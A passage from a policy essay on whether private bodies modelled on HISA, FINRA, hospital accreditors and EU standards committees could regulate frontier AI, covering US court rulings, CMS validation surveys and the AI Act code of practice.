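Both sides want the Supreme Court to decide. Oklahoma and other states that lost in the Sixth Circuit petitioned the Court in May 2026 (Supreme Court docket, *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al*, 2026). The federal government has asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In the Oklahoma case, the government's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes HISA as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. The petitions were still pending on 8 September.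 The Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold, so HISA continued to operate in most of that circuit, but litigation had stopped enforcement in Louisiana and West Virginia.

HISA has also lost a case over its fees. It charged each state's racing industry partly according to prize money, which meant high fees for the tracks with the richest races. Churchill Downs, which runs the Kentucky Derby, sued after being billed about $2 million. Bloomberg Law's *Court Declares FTC-Approved Horse Racing Fee Framework Unlawful* (2026) reports that a federal judge held in April 2026 that the formula was arbitrary, even though the FTC had approved it. HISA now charges by the number of horses that start. An AI body that charged by revenue, computing power or number of models could expect a similar suit from whichever developer paid most, so Congress would do well to put the formula in the statute.

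### Punishment before review

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, has considered a case about expulsion, the most serious penalty a private regulator can impose. FINRA had ordered Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, to stop certain practices, and in 2023 it opened a fast-track case to expel the firm for allegedly disobeying that order. If FINRA won, the expulsion would take effect at once. The SEC could review it later, but by then Alpine might have lost its customers and closed.

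In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm this way before the SEC had reviewed the merits, but it let the disciplinary hearing go ahead. The ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA may collect a fine before review.

Taken together, the cases leave the drafters of an AI statute with a fairly clear idea of the safest course.

| Power of the private body | Strictest ruling | More permissive ruling, or limit |
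|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | The agency must be able to refuse a rule on policy grounds (Fifth Circuit, 2022) | The agency's approval may be routine (Supreme Court, 2025) |
| Investigating and bringing charges | The agency must be able to approve or stop these decisions (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | It is enough that the agency could require this by rule (Sixth Circuit, 2025) |
| Fines and suspensions | Review after the penalty has begun is not enough (Fifth Circuit, 2026) | Later review by a judge and the FTC is enough (Sixth Circuit, 2025) |
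| Expulsion from the industry | The agency must review the merits first (D.C. Circuit, 2024) | Preliminary ruling |

Prior review delays the response to immediate dangers. Suppose an AI standards body discovers that a model already on sale can break into hospital networks. If the agency takes three months to review the body's order to withdraw the model, hospitals remain exposed in the meantime. The agency therefore needs its own emergency power, usable within days, and staff who can understand the evidence that quickly.

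The owners and trainers also brought a due process claim, arguing from *Carter Coal* that HISA let people regulate their competitors. They lost because they could not show that HISA's directors had a financial interest in regulating rivals, and the 2020 Act keeps people with a financial stake in racehorses off the board. An AI board with seats for Google and OpenAI would be more vulnerable to this claim. Thomas's independent majority and the agency's approval of every rule would help the board defend against it.

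### Who can dismiss the officials

Much of the recent enthusiasm for private bodies comes from two Supreme Court decisions about the president's power to dismiss officials.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that two layers of protection from dismissal left the president with too little control over the PCAOB. The SEC's power to dismiss board members was limited, and the Court assumed that the president's power to dismiss SEC commissioners was similarly limited. A president unhappy with a board member therefore had to rely on commissioners who were themselves protected. The Court removed the limit on the SEC's power to dismiss board members and otherwise left the board as it was.

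*Trump v. Slaughter* concerned the president's power over the FTC, which supervises HISA. President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in March 2025 without giving any of the reasons that the FTC's statute required. As Gadinis reads it, the Court's June 2026 decision put the FTC and nearly every other agency under the president's control.

Thomas and others rightly conclude that a private board would be more independent than an agency, since the president can dismiss an AI commissioner but not a director chosen by a private corporation. But the nondelegation doctrine limits what that independence can achieve, because the courts require an agency to control the private body's rules. If a private board adopts a sixty-day testing rule and the president wants thirty days, he can tell the agency to reject the rule, and he can replace the agency's head if she refuses. The more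 completely the agency controls the board's rules, the more control the president gets over them through the agency.

The board could still propose the sixty-day rule in public and explain why thirty days was too short. Once the rule was in force, an agency that wanted to weaken it would normally have to publish its own proposal, take comments and defend the change in court. The president could not fill the board with loyalists, as he could a commission. These protections would slow a determined president and make his decision visible, but they would not stop him.

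The same independence also weakens the board's legal position. The National HBPA, the owners' and trainers' association, complains in *HBPA Confident That 5th Circuit Will Rule HISA Unconstitutional a Third Time* that the FTC cannot appoint or remove HISA's directors. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the FCC appointed the private company's board and approved its budget. Thomas would let his AI agency veto candidates but not dismiss directors, so the agency would lack one of the three powers that the Fifth Circuit used to distinguish FINRA from HISA. It could have the other two, and in his July design it would also impose most suspensions and large fines itself. If the agency also had to approve investigations and charges, the design would have a reasonable chance even in the Fifth Circuit.

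Congress could instead let the agency appoint the directors, but that creates a different problem. To decide whether a nominally private corporation is part of the government, courts largely use a test from *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), a case about the passenger railway Amtrak. They ask whether Congress created the corporation by statute, whether it serves governmental objectives, and whether the government keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. If so, its senior members may count as federal officers, and the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint them. The PCAOB meets that requirement because the SEC appoints its members. But the SEC can also dismiss them, and in 2025 its chairman got the PCAOB's chair to resign by asking.

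### Whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional

Some lawyers think the Appointments Clause rules out a FINRA for AI, however Congress arranges its supervision. Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because it examines firms, enforces federal law and writes regulations without any properly appointed officers. His organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made the same argument in court in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. Berry (2026) argues similarly in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the clause applies to the directors of any private body to which Congress has given government power.

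The case law so far is against those who bring Appointments Clause claims. Even the Fifth Circuit, the court least friendly to HISA, rejected the claim because HISA counts as private under *Lebron*. Supporters of private regulation can add that FINRA's rules usually need the SEC's approval, so properly appointed officers decide what becomes law.

Morgan still has a point about *Lebron*. If the clause applies only when the government appoints the board, Congress can avoid it by giving up control over appointments. The directors with the fewest ties to elected officials then face the fewest constitutional rules on their appointment. A Reason Foundation brief, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, accordingly argues that the test should be whether a director holds a continuing position with significant authority under federal law, even if the director is nominally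 private.

If the Supreme Court agreed, Congress could still give an AI body industry funding and high salaries, as it did with the PCAOB, but a public official would have to appoint the directors. Morgan's claim that there "can't be a FINRA for AI" would then be right about a board that the industry elects. A body with most of the advantages Thomas wants would still be possible, though it would not be independent from the president.

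Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, starts out more sympathetic. In *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts the usual arguments about expertise and speed. He adds that foreign governments may trust an independent evaluator more than one run entirely by the United States, an argument the other proposals mostly leave out. But he calls the case for delegation "incomplete" because its advocates may not have confronted the constitutional barriers.

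In his Cato Institute article, Frazier sorts a regulator's tasks by how coercive they are. Private bodies could do research, write testing methods and carry out audits. A mixed body could issue provisional certificates or recommend repairs under published criteria. Only a federal agency could compel disclosure, impose a penalty or keep a model off the market, unless an independent agency review came first. He also wants Congress to set deadlines for that review and decide in advance whether a developer could release a model with temporary safeguards during an appeal.

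This fits the cases well, because when a private laboratory reports a test result, only the agency that acts on it exercises government power. But an agency can come to depend on the laboratory. If none of the agency's staff can question a finding, the laboratory in effect makes the decision to block a model, and *Consumers' Research* suggests that the courts would not object.

Frazier's plan to divide the testing among several bodies is less convincing for frontier models. He would put cybersecurity evaluators under the government's cybersecurity agency and biological ones under the health department, with CAISI setting a common minimum. But a single frontier model can help with both cyber and biological attacks, so its developer would need approval from both bodies, and a safeguard that satisfied one might interfere with the other's tests. Frazier himself warns that developers would try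 to choose the more lenient supervisor. The constitutional benefit comes from keeping coercive decisions in government, which Congress could do just as easily with a single private evaluator.

### Voluntary bodies and antitrust law

SAFA, the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, avoids nearly all of these constitutional limits. The nondelegation doctrine applies when the federal government gives power to a private actor, and the government has given SAFA none. A developer can ignore SAFA's standards without breaking the law. That would change if Congress required every developer to follow whatever standards SAFA had in force at the time, because SAFA could then change the law by revising its standards.

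A voluntary body faces antitrust risk instead. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and rivals who write standards together are making an agreement. Courts usually accept this because common standards can make products safer and easier to compare, but they are much less tolerant when firms use the process to shut out a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The association rejected it by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the leading steel producer had no antitrust immunity, even though many states copied the association's code into law.

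A safety purpose does not excuse every restraint on competition either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for the public, reasoning that Congress had already decided it was good. An agreement among developers to slow down together, which Hassabis wants to allow in an emergency, looks uncomfortably similar. A shared test for biological danger would be much easier to defend, particularly if each developer could decide for itself how to act on its own result.

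*Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends open procedures, a fair hearing for firms that face penalties, and tight limits on the information members share. It also recommends that the government use its purchasing to encourage good standards. These precautions would lower the risk, but each also weakens safety in some way. Developers that share less about their unreleased models will learn less from one another's mistakes, and a body that fears a lawsuit from Cohere may hesitate to declare an open-weight model unsafe even when it is.

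Public supervision can also help with antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), brokers had agreed to charge customers fixed commissions, which would ordinarily be illegal price-fixing. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply, because Congress had given the SEC power over those commissions and the SEC had used it. If a statute put an AI body under an agency's supervision, the body could get similar protection for rules the agency had reviewed. The statute could instead include an express exemption, like the one Thomas wants for safety coordination. Without either, SAFA's members would have to judge for themselves how far they could cooperate without breaking antitrust law.

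## Hospital accreditation: private inspection checked by government inspection

The horse-racing cases depended on how much power an agency must have over a private body. An agency also has to know when the private body has failed, and American hospital regulation produced a way to measure that. For decades, state inspectors revisited a sample of hospitals soon after a private inspector had examined them, and recorded how often the private inspector had missed a serious problem.

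Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for Americans over 65, pays only hospitals that meet federal health and safety requirements. State inspectors can check this on behalf of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. A hospital can instead pay a private accreditor to inspect it, if CMS has approved the accreditor's programme. If the hospital passes, CMS "deems" it to have met the requirements. Healthcare Dive reports that nine in ten hospitals qualify this way and that accreditors visit about every three years. The largest accreditor is the Joint Commission.

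### The Joint Commission's special status

Medical and hospital associations founded the Joint Commission in 1951. When Congress created Medicare in 1965, the government had about a year to approve thousands of hospitals, and the Joint Commission already inspected many of them. The law therefore accepted its accreditation as proof that a hospital met nearly all the federal requirements, and barred the government from setting requirements stricter than the Joint Commission's. Congress removed that limit in 1972 and provided for the government to inspect a sample of accredited hospitals.

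These inspections could embarrass the Joint Commission, but CMS could not withdraw the Commission's approval because it was written into statute. GAO's *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004) examined the results for 500 accredited hospitals from 2000 to 2002. State inspectors had found serious deficiencies in 157 of them, and the Joint Commission had found none in 123 of those. GAO suggested that Congress give CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as over other accreditors. Congress did so in 2008, as GAO later recorded, and the Joint Commission needed CMS's approval after a two-year transition.

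The Joint Commission suspended its visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and a federal inspector general later found that CMS lacked the power to make sure accredited hospitals were prepared.

### How a validation survey works

A repeat inspection is officially called a look-back validation survey. CMS describes the procedure in *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the rule that abolished these surveys.

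1. CMS decides how many repeat inspections each accreditor will face, based on its number of facilities and the available budget.
2. The accreditor carries out its own full inspection.
3. Within 60 days, state inspectors carry out another full inspection without knowing what the accreditor found.
4. The state inspectors grade each problem. A "condition-level" deficiency is one that substantially limits a hospital's ability to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety.
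5. CMS compares the two sets of findings. It counts a condition-level deficiency as missed if the accreditor reported nothing comparable and the problem was probably there during the first visit.

CMS can also act against the hospital, ending its deemed status over a serious deficiency and putting it under state supervision until it complies.

CMS combines the results into a disparity rate:

disparity rate = (repeat inspections with at least one missed condition-level deficiency ÷ all repeat inspections) × 100

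A rate of 42% therefore means that accreditors missed at least one serious problem in 42% of repeat inspections, not that they missed 42% of serious problems. An accreditor that caught four of a hospital's five serious problems gets the same mark for that hospital as one that missed all five. Hospitals with no serious problems also lower the rate, though the accreditor had nothing to miss there. On CMS's formula, the Joint Commission's rate in GAO's sample was 123 ÷ 500, or 25%. Among only the hospitals with serious deficiencies, it was 123 ÷ 157, or 78%. GAO asked CMS to change its method for this reason, but in 2019 CMS was still dividing by all repeat inspections.

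| Type of facility | Rate, fiscal 2018 | Rate, fiscal 2019 | Repeat inspections, fiscal 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 47% | 42% | 99 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 38% | 45% | 20 |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 41% | 46% | 13 |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 41% | 34% | 67 |
| Hospices | 16% | 19% | 32 |
| Home health agencies | 19% | 8% | 84 |

These figures come from CMS's reports to Congress and are averages across all the approved accreditors. The 99 hospitals were 3% of the 3,332 that had qualified through accreditation. With a sample that small, chance could move the rate by about ten percentage points in either direction, so the fall from 47% to 42% may not reflect a real change. The figure for critical access hospitals is based on about six facilities out of 13. Even with a generous allowance for chance, accreditors missed something serious in roughly a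 third of the hospitals.

How much this matters to patients depends on what the accreditors missed. According to Plunkett's *2020 Report to Congress*, they mostly missed problems with buildings, fire safety, infection control and patients' rights. The disparity rate treats a faulty fire door and poor infection control alike if both reach condition level, even though the door may never hurt anyone and poor infection control can harm patients every week.

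Accreditors and hospitals objected that a hospital can change in the weeks between two inspections. This is true, but it does not clearly make the rate too high. A hospital that has just had a bad report has a strong reason to fix the problems before anyone returns, which would leave state inspectors less to find. Standards could also slip after the accreditor left, and CMS had to judge from the evidence whether a problem already existed when the accreditor visited.

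A better objection is that the rate is calculated as if state inspectors were always right. It does not count serious problems that the accreditor found and the state missed. CMS also had no baseline for how often two state teams would disagree about the same hospital. If they disagreed a quarter of the time, a 42% rate would be much weaker evidence against the accreditors.

### Whether patients do better in accredited hospitals

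A 2018 BMJ study by Miranda Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 inspected by state agencies, covering more than four million Medicare patients. Among patients admitted for one of 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at the others, a difference that did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance. The death rate after surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Medical patients at accredited hospitals were slightly less likely to be readmitted, but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission did no better than those accredited by its competitors.

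Hospitals choose who inspects them, and those that choose the state are often small and rural, so the study cannot isolate the effect of accreditation. It also compares two kinds of inspection that check much the same federal requirements, so it provides little evidence about what would happen without inspection. It does weaken the claim that privately accredited hospitals are safer.

Michael Barnett, Andrew Olenski and Anupam Jena found better evidence that inspections affect care. Their 2017 study in JAMA Internal Medicine compared patients admitted during unannounced Joint Commission visits with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the weeks before and after. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during the visits and 7.21% for the others. At major teaching hospitals, the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%. Staff apparently took more care while inspectors were in the building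 and then went back to normal, so inspectors see somewhat better care than most patients get.

### From repeating inspections to watching them

CMS began testing another method in 2018. State inspectors observed accreditors' teams during 30 inspections in 17 states. Some teams kept to a strict timetable even when a problem needed a closer look, and others accepted verbal assurances that the facility complied without checking records or observing for themselves. Some accreditors relied on yes-or-no checks that could miss subtle hospital-wide problems.

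The observers' findings produce a different score, the process disparity rate:

process disparity rate = (conditions the team should have examined − conditions it examined) ÷ conditions it should have examined × 100

A team that examined 75 conditions out of 100 would score 25%.

The pandemic halted the repeat inspections in 2020, and CMS never resumed them. In February 2024 it proposed both repeating accreditors' inspections and observing them. Most commenters wanted it to phase out or abandon the repeat inspections, which put hospitals through two full inspections within 60 days. CMS agreed, and under the final rule, published in June 2026 and effective a year later, it will only observe accreditors' inspections.

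Observation is less of a burden on hospitals, and it can reveal why an accreditor misses problems. But the new rate measures whether inspectors examined each condition, so a team that examined them all and overlooked a serious problem under each one would still score zero, the best possible result. CMS had also worried that accreditors would send their best inspectors when they expected observers, but it was reassured during the pilot because the same inspectors seldom reappeared. Ordinary inspectors may still be more careful when watched, just as hospital staff are. State inspectors will continue to find some missed problems by investigating complaints, but complaints are not a random sample. CMS's 2024 plan to keep both methods was better.

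The rule gives CMS a more useful response to a bad score. CMS could already withdraw an accreditor's approval, but that would leave state agencies with many more hospitals to inspect, so in practice it raised problems in conversation or by letter. An accreditor with an unacceptable score must now submit a correction plan, which CMS will publish. Publishing the plan matters because the law forbids CMS to publish most accreditors' inspection reports unless they relate to enforcement action.

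For frontier AI, CAISI could retest a random sample of models soon after a private tester had passed them, without seeing the tester's results, and publish how often it found a serious danger that the tester had missed. It could test an identical copy of each model, which would remove the accreditors' objection about timing. But there are few frontier releases, so CAISI might have to retest most of them to get a reliable rate.

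### Selling advice to the hospitals being inspected

Some accreditors also sell consulting to the hospitals they accredit, including "mock surveys" that rehearse the real inspection. The fees give an accreditor a reason to overlook problems at a hospital that bought its advice, so that the advice looks effective, or to exaggerate problems so that it can sell more. Arthur Andersen's non-audit work for Enron created a similar conflict. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS Rule Seeks to Address Accrediting Organization Conflicts of Interest* reports that URAC, an accreditor that sells no consulting, compares such consulting to handing out the answers to a test.

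When CMS asked in 2018 for opinions on accreditors selling consulting to the facilities they accredit, the 128 responses split about evenly. Most of those defending the practice were accreditors or facilities that bought consulting. They argued that accreditors know the requirements best, that their advice makes hospitals safer, and that "firewalls" keep inspectors from learning which problems the consultants worked on. CMS replied that the conflict of interest could affect the final accreditation decision even if the inspectors knew nothing about the consulting. That is a sound reason for a restriction, but it doesn't show that consulting clients have had easier inspections.

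The best-known cases don't show that consulting income made the accreditor lenient either. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal described hospitals with severe safety problems whose accreditor also sold consulting. CMS expelled two of them from Medicare, yet they kept their accreditation and could still advertise it. The accreditor was evidently too slow to withdraw its approval, but the reason could have been its ordinary accreditation fees or caution. Under the new rule, accreditors must withdraw accreditation from any facility that CMS expels (CMS, 2026).

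The 2024 proposal would have barred an accreditor from selling consulting to a client before its first inspection, during the 12 months before each later one, or in response to a complaint the accreditor had received about the client. The final rule keeps this approach but applies it to a narrower, defined set of services and leaves accreditors free to offer general education. CMS (2026) confirmed when announcing the rule that mock surveys are covered. If an accreditor inspects a hospital in July 2027 and is due back in July 2030, it could sell the hospital a mock survey until July 2029. After that, the hospital would have to hire an independent consultant or another accreditor.

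A year's gap between consulting and inspection makes it harder for an accreditor to coach a hospital just before inspecting it. But a hospital that pays its accreditor for advice in the second year will still expect to pass in the third. Banning accreditors from consulting for their own clients altogether would have been simpler to enforce, and hospitals could have bought the same help elsewhere.

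The rule also keeps an accreditor's owners, inspectors and other employees away from inspections of facilities in which they or their close relatives have an interest. CMS noted that accreditors' board members often run hospitals that the same accreditor inspects, and in 2024 it asked the public whether this was also a conflict of interest. Whatever happens to accreditors' consulting business, hospitals will still choose and pay their accreditors, and a hospital that dislikes a strict accreditor can pay a competitor instead.

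## European technical standards and the AI Act's code of practice

For many products, European Union law states a broad aim, private standards bodies write the detailed requirements, and manufacturers often check their own compliance. This is roughly the opposite of American hospital accreditation, in which the government writes the requirements and accreditors inspect hospitals against them.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies this method to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, it relies on a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting developers. Company employees help to write the standards but could only comment on the code. Comparing the two is therefore a rough test of whether it matters who drafts them.

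### How a private standard acquires legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission usually requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. If the Commission accepts a standard, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a firm following this "harmonised standard" meets the requirements it covers.

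The AI Act will require a company that sells software for ranking job applicants to have a documented quality management system, and the standard EN 18286 sets out what that system should contain. Britain's standards body published the standard in July 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems*). Companies that follow it have been presumed to meet the requirement only since the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, which Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* dates to October. An authority that finds such a company's system inadequate now has to overcome that presumption. The company can use another method, as British employers can under HSE's guidance, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

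*Bias baked in* (2025), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, points out that most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. A loosely worded standard is easier to exploit when no outside inspector checks a product before it goes on sale.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard, because such a standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. The case began after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone swelled and cracked the building, and the builder spent about €1.5 million on repairs and sued. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone. The Court relied on the Commission's control of the standard-setting process, much as American courts ask whether an agency controls a private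 rule-maker.

If standards are law, people should be able to read them, but standards bodies earn money by selling them. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court annulled the refusal, finding an overriding public interest in access to the law.

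The Commission reads that ruling narrowly, arguing that drafts and minutes are not law and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, an April 2026 letter from the official who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that the Court did not rule on minutes or lists of participants. The right to read a finished standard therefore doesn't extend to finding out who argued for its wording.

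### The Commission's controls, from request to replacement

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, on ten subjects including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It revised the request in 2025, after the Act had passed. Standards bodies can decline a request, but if CEN and CENELEC accept this one, they must report every six months, including on how they have helped small companies and civil society take part.

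A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts the standards. The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials are registered there as observers and advisers. They explain the law and point out problems but do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found faults in their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

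Once a standard is finished, the Commission assesses it against a checklist. For example, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and other people should be able to reproduce its tests. The Commission has often hired consultants for this work, including from the accounting firm EY, but it is using its own staff for the AI standards. This avoids a conflict of interest, since EY advises technology companies and has people on JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards.

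The Commission then decides whether to publish the reference. If it refuses, companies can still use the standard but get no presumption of conformity. The Commission can't edit the text, and it says it has no power over technical content that meets the legal requirements. If two safeguards would both satisfy the Act and the committee chooses the weaker one, the Commission has to accept it. The SEC is in a similar position when it reviews a FINRA rule, though it can rewrite the rule afterwards.

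After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object that a standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

The Commission's strongest power is to replace the standards bodies' work. Article 41 of the AI Act lets it write "common specifications", which give companies that follow them the same presumption of conformity as the standards do. It can write them if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights, and if no suitable standard has already been cited or is expected within a reasonable time. FERC has no equivalent power over the electric grid's standards.

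So far the Commission has preferred not to use its power to adopt common specifications. By February 2026 the standards were well overdue, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use the power and might issue guidance to fill the gap. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. One practical reason for its reluctance is that it would have to write the detailed technical text it had asked others to write. The power is still useful as a threat, but less so if the standards bodies can miss a deadline without the Commission using it.

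### Who writes the AI standards

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the membership of JTC 21, and their code of conduct restricts participants from identifying one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore compiled its own list of 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for those who said they belonged to the committee or whom others described as members. A few came from conference biographies and similar sources.

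| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together made up 55% of the Observatory's list. The list was incomplete, since the Observatory could not confirm every membership and the Commission put the total at more than 200. The Observatory saw no reason to expect bias in who advertised their membership. That seems optimistic, since consultants have a commercial reason to advertise theirs.

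The Commission answered that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a JTC 21 working group's survey of members in March 2025. The results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check them. Two months before the survey, the Commission had acknowledged to the Observatory that industry was still the majority.

The two counts may conflict less than they appear to, because the corporate share depends heavily on how consultants are classified. If all the consultants in the Observatory's sample counted as independent, corporations would have only 38% of the members. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly, so outsiders cannot tell which classification is fairer.

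Headcounts also don't measure voting power. National standards bodies vote on the drafts, while the four EU-funded groups that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have no vote. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies. One participant told the Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". Large American utilities have a comparable advantage at NERC, where affiliated companies can vote in several segments.

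CEN and CENELEC's written response to the Ombudsman's inquiry mostly describes their procedures. Anyone can comment on each draft during a public enquiry, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) confirms that commenters need not belong to a national standards body. The two organisations also point to a website and the newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers. The Commission adds that companies have the necessary expertise and will be the standards' main users, and that the small-business group leads the working group on quality and risk management. These arrangements make it easier to take part, but an outsider still cannot find out whether a particular clause came from a company that will have to follow it.

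The history of EN 18286 is better evidence of influence than any headcount. According to participants whom the Observatory interviewed, large American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. But the standard covered risks to the organisation using it, whereas the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. One expert warned that this definition of risk could have let companies balance human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and the committee developed EN 18286 instead.

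In that case the Commission's assessment worked as a check on industry. The argument also delayed work on the subject by more than a year, and some participants suspected that companies were stalling to keep the work at the international level, where they had more influence. This is plausible, but the study gives no direct evidence for it.

The Observatory also took its complaint about secrecy to the European Ombudsman. The Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

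### Late standards and a later law

The standards were due by August 2025, a year before the rules for high-risk systems were to apply, according to the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith. That October, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The aim was to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members thought using this small group could undermine consensus. Despite the plan, several standards were expected only by April 2027, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*.

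Legislators postponed the law's high-risk rules instead. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) attributes them partly to the missing standards and partly to governments' delays in naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. Parliament and member states reached a deal in May 2026. Under the deal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the rules will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI built into other products from 2 August 2028. The member states gave their final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

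It would have been unfair to enforce detailed duties before companies knew how to meet them. But the postponement gave companies an extra 16 months without those duties for stand-alone systems, and an extra year for AI built into other products, because a private committee was late. This gives a company that dislikes a law a reason to slow the committee down. Common specifications exist partly to remove that incentive, and they would do so better if the Commission had to issue them after a missed deadline.

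In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standard-setting. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) says the changes are meant to speed up the process and give smaller companies more representation.

### A code written by independent experts

JTC 21's standards cover high-risk uses of AI, not the development of frontier models. The Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes frontier models. Until harmonised standards exist for these duties, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply.

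The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, selected 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs in September 2024, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake. They worked in four groups and published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals took part in the consultation. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late, and the Commission and member states endorsed it as adequate on 1 August.

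Developers had better access than other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, without other groups. Its later study, *Coded for Privileged Access*, argues that large technology companies used their position to weaken the rules. But developers still had to persuade chairs who did not work for them and who had to be free of financial interests that could compromise their independence. The Commission refuses to apply its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups to JTC 21, because they would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. The code's drafters got that expertise by consulting the companies.

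The code was also much faster to produce. It took a little over nine months from the chairs' appointment, while EN 18286 reached the Official Journal 41 months after the Commission's first request. This comparison somewhat overstates the code's advantage, because the code is less technically detailed and did not need approval from national standards bodies.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, also argues against leaving frontier AI to the traditional standards bodies. After interviewing 50 experts, mainly about bias in language models, Roberts and Ziosi concluded that these bodies suit well-established problems and should work with more agile organisations on newer ones. Ziosi was a vice-chair of the code, so she had a stake in one of the alternatives. Still, Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and frontier developers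 now release new models every few months.

### What signing brings, and who refused

A developer that signs the code gets a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and said it would focus on whether they kept their commitments. Companies that did not sign would have to explain their own methods of complying and could expect more requests for information. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The code does not carry the full presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards.

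OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using methods that reflect the "state of the art". The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods these developers generally accept as best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology beyond best practice. If a university published a clearly better way to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks, signatories could be expected to adopt it even if none of them had used it before.

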